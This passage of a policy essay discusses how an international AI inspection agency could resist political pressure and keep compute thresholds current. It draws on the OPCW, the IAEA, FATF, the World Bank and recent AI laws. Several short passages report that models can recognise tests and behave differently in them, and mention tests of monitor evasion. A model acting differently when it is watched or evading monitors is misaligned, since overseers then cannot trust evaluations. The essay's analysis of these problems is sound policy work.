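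The OPCW's new attribution team reexamined the case and reported in January 2023. It concluded, again on reasonable grounds, that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. The team considered 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and it examined and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. Syria and Russia rejected the report. After the Syrian government fell, medical workers who had denied the attack told the news agency AFP that officials had forced them to.

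The evidence strongly favours the attribution team. But the OPCW took more than three and a half years after the first leak to answer the dissenters' theory in detail, and in the meantime Russia could quote a genuine internal document against the organisation. If the OPCW had published Henderson's assessment in 2019 with a reply from the other engineers, readers could have compared the two and would have learned little from the leak.

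### Numbers can bend too

An agency that publishes only figures can also come under pressure. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017, a draft of the next edition showed China falling from 78th place to 85th while the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital.

The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to improve China's position. Staff considered changing the method, such as by counting Hong Kong's results as part of China's. In the end they altered some of China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China stayed in 78th place. The firm also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's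 and Azerbaijan's data in a later edition.

Georgieva denied putting improper pressure on anyone. By then she was head of the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter and declared its full confidence in her. The Bank stopped publishing the rankings.

Staff produced China's new rank by making small changes to a few figures. They had room to do this because many of the figures came from experts' answers about a standard hypothetical company, and those answers were open to argument. Test scores for AI models leave similar room, since somebody has to decide whether a half-correct answer counts. Staff who know which country or company will benefit can settle doubtful answers in its favor.

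### A model is not a uranium sample

Two competent laboratories that analyse parts of the same uranium sample should get the same result within a known margin of error, because the uranium's enrichment does not depend on the chemist.

The result of an AI evaluation depends much more on the testers. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because the testers asked in the wrong way or gave up too soon. Developers also report that their models can recognize some tests and behave differently in them. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training logs doesn't solve this problem.

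Some of the example agency's work would still resemble nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count chips, read electricity meters and check sales records. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls the harder part of the work the "last mile" problem. He observes that large-scale uranium enrichment is easier to verify than a decision to build a bomb. Similarly, an agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

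Brundage also points out that the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. A dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours or minutes. If so, governments would have no time to study raw data and reach their own verdicts.

The example agency's inspectors should therefore judge only whether a developer has exceeded a limit, and leave questions of intent and punishment to governments. Their verdicts should also reflect that testing can show a breach more conclusively than it can show safety. If two teams observe a model doing something forbidden, the inspectors can declare a breach. If they find no breach, they should never certify the model as safe, but they could report that they found none in 600 hours of testing and describe the access they had.

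### Keeping the judgement honest

**Split samples.** The OPCW divides the samples its inspectors collect and sends them to at least two laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it knows. The host government may keep a portion too. Splitting an AI model should be even easier, because every copy is identical. The risk is theft, so the copy should stay on the developer's premises under a joint seal. Inspectors could take away a digital fingerprint, a short number that is computed from the model file and changes if anyone alters it. They could later use it to check that the developer had released the model they tested. Split samples can establish which model the teams examined, but not whether either team examined it well.

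Suppose that the agency accuses a developer only when two rival laboratories both find a breach, and each laboratory catches 80% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, they will together confirm 64 of the 100 breaches in the earlier illustration.

| False-alarm rates of the two laboratories | False accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | about 2 | 97% |
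| 20% and 5% | 9 | 88% |
| 20% and 20% | 36 | 64% |

Even when pressure has corrupted one laboratory, the other makes the agency's accusations far more reliable than the 64% that a single honest laboratory achieved, but the agency misses 16 more breaches. The gain also disappears if the laboratories make the same mistakes, for example because both use a test that the model recognizes. Each laboratory should write its own tests, and the two should come from countries that are not close allies. But an American and a Chinese laboratory might disagree about every important case, so the agency would need a third from another country.

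**Methods fixed in advance.** World Bank staff looked for new methods after they had seen China's draft rank. The example agency's inspectors should write down their tests, scoring rules and pass mark before they start, and give a sealed copy to an outsider. If they discover something the plan did not foresee, they should be free to add tests, as long as they label them as late additions in the report. Scorers should not know which developer's model gave each answer.

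Any inspector who worked on a case should be able to add a signed two-page dissent to the report, and the rest of the team should have to answer it. An accused government will quote the dissent, some inspectors may dissent to please their own governments, and a dissent can be ignored. In 2002 the US State Department's intelligence bureau put on record its doubts that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded anyway. But when a dissent is on record, people can check later who was right. Readers can also judge a finding better if they read in the report that one inspector in six disagreed than if they learn it from a leak.

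The OPCW chooses many of the chemical plants it visits with a weighted lottery run by computer. If the example agency chose the sites for 20 of its 40 annual inspections by lot from 100 declared sites, and five of those 100 were hiding something, it would have a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. Nobody could fairly call those visits persecution, although American sites would still get most of them if the lottery gave more weight to larger sites. A lottery can't find undeclared sites, so the other 20 inspections should follow evidence, including tips from governments. After some years, the agency could compare the results of the two kinds of inspection. If one government's tips uncovered breaches no more often than the lottery did, inspectors would have good reason to stop relying on them.

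## Whether an agency's rules can keep pace with AI

Inspectors who write down their tests in advance are harder to pressure, but both those tests and the rule that decides which models they inspect can go out of date.

A fixed rule leaves little room for favouritism. If the example agency must inspect every model trained with more than a set number of operations, its director-general cannot quietly exempt one. A director-general who can choose which models to inspect can respond to a new danger within a week, but every developer chosen will ask why its rival was not. Legislators face a similar choice, because early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma.

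Principal-agent theory supports fixed rules, because governments can easily check whether staff have followed them. Lall's findings support giving staff discretion. Barnett and Finnemore would expect a bureaucracy to keep a fixed rule long after it had stopped working. The nuclear inspectors have tried both approaches, so their history is a good test of these views.

### Counting fuel in Iraq

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections of its nuclear material. The standard inspection agreement, which governments had negotiated in 1970 and 1971, worked like an audit of declared material. Inspectors normally visited only agreed points in declared facilities. The number of visits depended mostly on how much material a country had, so Canada, West Germany and Japan received a large share of the inspections, while Iraq got about two visits a year.

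In November 1990, inspectors counted the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found none missing. Thousands of Iraqis were secretly working to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at places the inspectors had never seen. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying away parts of calutrons, huge magnetic machines like those that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

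Iraq had also planned to break the rule the inspectors were enforcing. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared fuel, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors would eventually have noticed the missing fuel, but their visits were six months apart, so they might have noticed too late.

### Habit or orders?

Governments were more to blame for this failure than the IAEA's culture, because they had designed the audit. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries insisted on narrow access to keep inspectors away from commercial secrets. The agency's staff had also counted declared fuel for so long that they may have come to see a correct count as proof of good behaviour.

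Even so, the IAEA had more authority than it used. The standard agreement covered all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not. It also allowed "special inspections" of other places when the IAEA thought its information was inadequate. Before 1991 the IAEA had never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

A reform programme that the IAEA began in 1993 helps to separate the two causes, because staff had to sort their proposals by whether they needed new legal authority. The measures that needed no new authority, which the board approved in 1995, included wiping surfaces at declared sites to look for traces of undeclared work. The other measures needed each government's consent. Governments' limits explain why the IAEA had not already adopted the measures that needed consent, but not why it had waited to adopt the others.

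The first group also has explanations other than habit. Laboratories had become much better at analysing tiny traces, and staff may have expected the board to refuse to support a special inspection. Staff also had little idea where to look, because governments with spy satellites told them very little. States' restrictions were probably the main cause of the failure in Iraq, and the staff's habits narrowed inspections further.

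### The Additional Protocol

The measures that needed consent became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice.

Principal-agent theorists can count this as a success, because governments saw that their instructions were inadequate and changed them. But they did so only after a secret weapons programme was exposed, and the protocol binds only countries that accept it. About 40 had brought it into force by the end of 2003 and more than 140 have now, but Brazil and Egypt have long declined, and Iran has twice applied it and then stopped. A voluntary rule is least likely to bind a government with something to hide, which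 fits the view that governments are the main danger.

### Inspections tailored to each country

In the early 2000s, IAEA staff began planning inspections around a whole country instead of one facility at a time. They asked how that country could most quickly get material for a bomb and where the signs would appear. Under this state-level approach, two countries with identical reactors might receive different inspections. Japan and Canada could have fewer routine visits once the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared work there.

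In 2012 a group of countries led by Russia, including Iran, Argentina and Brazil, objected to the approach. They complained that the board had never properly approved it, that staff could treat countries differently for subjective reasons, and that Western intelligence would steer inspectors towards Western governments' enemies. In 2014 the IAEA's director-general explained to the board at length that staff would rely on six factors, such as a country's technical capabilities and past cooperation, and would not consider the country's politics. The IAEA kept the approach, which now covers more than 130 countries.

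The objectors described what principal-agent theorists call slippage: staff had changed how they used their authority and did not fully explain the change until later. But some objectors also had their own reasons to prefer a predictable inspector. If the dispute is a guide, the example agency should publish its criteria for choosing sites before it applies them, because a list published after the first complaint will look like an excuse.

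### Passing the law and catching the launderer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which rates countries' controls on money laundering, moved from fixed rules to judgement because countries had learned to satisfy its rules on paper. The G7 group of rich countries created FATF in 1989 without a treaty, so FATF's members can change its standards without waiting for parliaments to ratify the changes.

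FATF's early evaluators mostly checked whether a country had adopted the right laws and institutions. Under a method FATF adopted in 2013, evaluators also rate 11 practical results, such as whether banks report suspicious payments and whether courts convict launderers. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. Yet it had rated nearly all the countries it assessed low or moderate on prevention by banks and other businesses.

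An experiment published in 2014 showed how wide that gap could be. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies, in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for properly certified identity documents, and in about a fifth it asked for no identity documents at all. But firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, apparently because international pressure on the havens had changed how firms there behaved as well as the laws.

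Rating results requires more judgement than checking laws, and FATF has been accused of bias. It put Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring in 2018, and in June 2021 kept it there although Pakistan had completed 26 of 27 agreed steps. A month later, India's foreign minister told party colleagues that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts. FATF said its decisions were technical, and it removed Pakistan in October 2022. The remark doesn't prove that India changed the outcome, but it gave Pakistan strong grounds to allege bias.

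### Why regulators count operations

Governments wanted a rule for AI that was as easy to check as a count of fuel rods. They could base one on the number of operations in a training run, which developers know roughly before they start. The chips and electricity are hard to hide, and for years more operations usually meant a more capable model.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. New York's law uses the same computing threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵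 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing such a risk.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is far stricter. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. Several models that already existed in 2025 were above the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴.

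The draft backs up these limits by restricting unmonitored computers to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At their full rated speed, these would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if better methods cut the operations needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that first needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and the 16 chips could train it in nine days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, though such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

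### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used considerably fewer. The table shows how the current laws and MIRI's draft would apply to models of different sizes.

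| Operations used in training | California and New York | European Union | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Banned |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered | Banned |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered unless designated | Banned |
| 5 × 10²³ | Not covered | Not covered unless designated | Needs approval and monitoring |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore fall below the American thresholds. Those above 10²⁵ would still meet the European one, and MIRI's draft would probably cover nearly all of the models. Anthropic would remain a "frontier developer" in California if it had trained even one model above the state's threshold. That seems likely, since "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's (2026) *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded that threshold. But California's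 requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

The forum user backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because secret projects could get by with less of it. The commenter replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan expects the gap to grow. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he thinks a developer that set itself no limits on the pace of research might stay at the frontier without using 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

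Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that this is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first objection, because a frontier model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The burden on smaller developers still matters, because although a lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, compliance would cost Anthropic a smaller share of its income than a new competitor.

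### Measuring ability instead

If the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, regulators could try to measure its abilities more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model, so a developer would not go below each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

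Kaplan considers loss a useful early warning but a poor limit, because it doesn't measure what models learn later from reinforcement learning. For example, 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, while OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

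Developers could also make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, though, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests. If regulators limited only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated checks, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 in the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

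He would combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade their monitors, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Outsiders would struggle to check such figures. METR stated its overall conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator that relied on these figures would have to get the facts from the company and then judge for itself what they meant.

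Capability scores also have a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing capability scale has equal steps the way a temperature scale does. A five-point rise might be a small improvement at one level and a big one at another, so a rule based on the size of an increase could be strict or lenient by accident. Regulators also can't score a model until it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it.

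Some legislators have tried basing thresholds on spending instead of computing operations. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill covering any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. Accountants can check spending, but better methods reduce costs as well as operations, so a spending threshold can also become outdated.

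The example agency should probably keep counting operations, but only to decide which developers must notify it. It could then use capability tests to decide which models need a full inspection. An outdated threshold would still miss some dangerous models, but a low one would require most developers to file only a short form, so the agency could set it well below the current frontier.

### How quickly treaties change

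Negotiators could put the number in the treaty itself or choose a faster way to change it.

| Method | An example of how long it took | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Enlarging the IAEA's board: unfinished after 27 years | Just over a third of members, by not ratifying |
| Technical annex | Adding Novichok nerve agents to the chemical weapons lists: 27 months after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England | A government that wants its own activities left out |
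| Tacit acceptance | New ferry safety rules: 31 months after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 | Members with enough weight to object |
| Expiry date | The UN-OPCW team in Syria: ended in 2017, when its mandate ran out | Anyone who can block a renewal |
| Scheduled review | California's definitions: first report due more than 15 months after SB 53 became law | Legislators who ignore the advice |
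| Emergency power | WHO's declaration on Ebola in 2014: more than four months after it learned of the outbreak | A director who acts for a favoured state, or fails to act |

Members can change the details in a technical annex without reopening the whole treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a conference of all members revise its annexes on the advice of a smaller council. The Novichok changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex still took 27 months because governments had to agree on which chemicals to list. For AI, they might argue just as long about what counts as a computing operation.

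The International Maritime Organization treats members that don't object to an amendment as having accepted it, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of members had accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 treaty, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The ferry rules took effect 18 months after members adopted them. But tacit acceptance can only speed up what happens after adoption, so it could not save the shipping climate plan. An AI treaty should count only the number of objectors, since weighting them by computing power would again favour the United States. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol go further and bind members without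 giving them a chance to object afterwards.

An expiry date forces members to reconsider a rule, but it also makes the rule easy for opponents to end, because they only have to block its renewal. Russia needed only one veto to end the joint team in Syria. If the example agency's threshold had an expiry date, a lower threshold should automatically replace it when it expires, so that nobody could gain by blocking renewal.

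A fixed review schedule is easy to agree on, but the reviews can easily be ignored. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions. The department can only offer guidance, as an analysis for the California State Assembly notes, so the legislature would still have to change the number. On 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, the department stopped accepting public comments for its first review.

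Mehta suggests a yearly review with a faster route for emergencies, based on how bank regulators have revised their rules. Officials would have to respond openly to a public index of how fast AI is advancing, but they would keep the final decision. This "guided discretion" makes favouritism easier to see, though Mehta acknowledges that it can't keep politics out. He cites the US government, which in 2023 tightened its rules for designating financial companies as systemically important and in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change.

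Emergency powers are, in theory, the fastest way to change an agency's rules. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would let its director-general change the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, by majority vote if consensus failed. The council would have 15 members and a quorum of ten, so six governments might be enough to make the change permanent. California's recommendations of November 2026 include the power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

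A director may be too reluctant to use such a power, although founders tend to worry about overuse. The Associated Press later reported, from internal documents, that WHO officials had hesitated to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa partly because they feared angering the affected governments and harming their economies. An AI agency's director who needed American and Chinese goodwill might hesitate for similar reasons.

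### A threshold that falls by default

The example agency could make change automatic, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Suppose its threshold for notification starts at 10²⁵ operations and falls by two-thirds every January unless 24 of the 35 board members vote to keep it. If better methods reduce the operations needed at the same rate, the threshold will keep applying to models of about the same ability. A government that wants to protect its developers would then have to win a public vote, because delaying the vote would no longer prevent the change.

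If progress slowed, though, the threshold would fall too far. After six years without a vote to keep it at its current level, it would be about 1.4 × 10²² operations, and the agency would receive forms from thousands of harmless projects. Exempting small companies, as California does from some of its requirements, would reduce the paperwork but might also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. It would be safer to keep the form short and let the board stop the threshold from falling further when the forms were no longer useful.

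After a sudden discovery, the director-general should still be able to lower the threshold for 30 days and publish the reasons, but never to raise it, so a company could not use the power to escape inspection. A government might try to use it against a developer in a rival country, so any change should apply to every developer, including that government's own.
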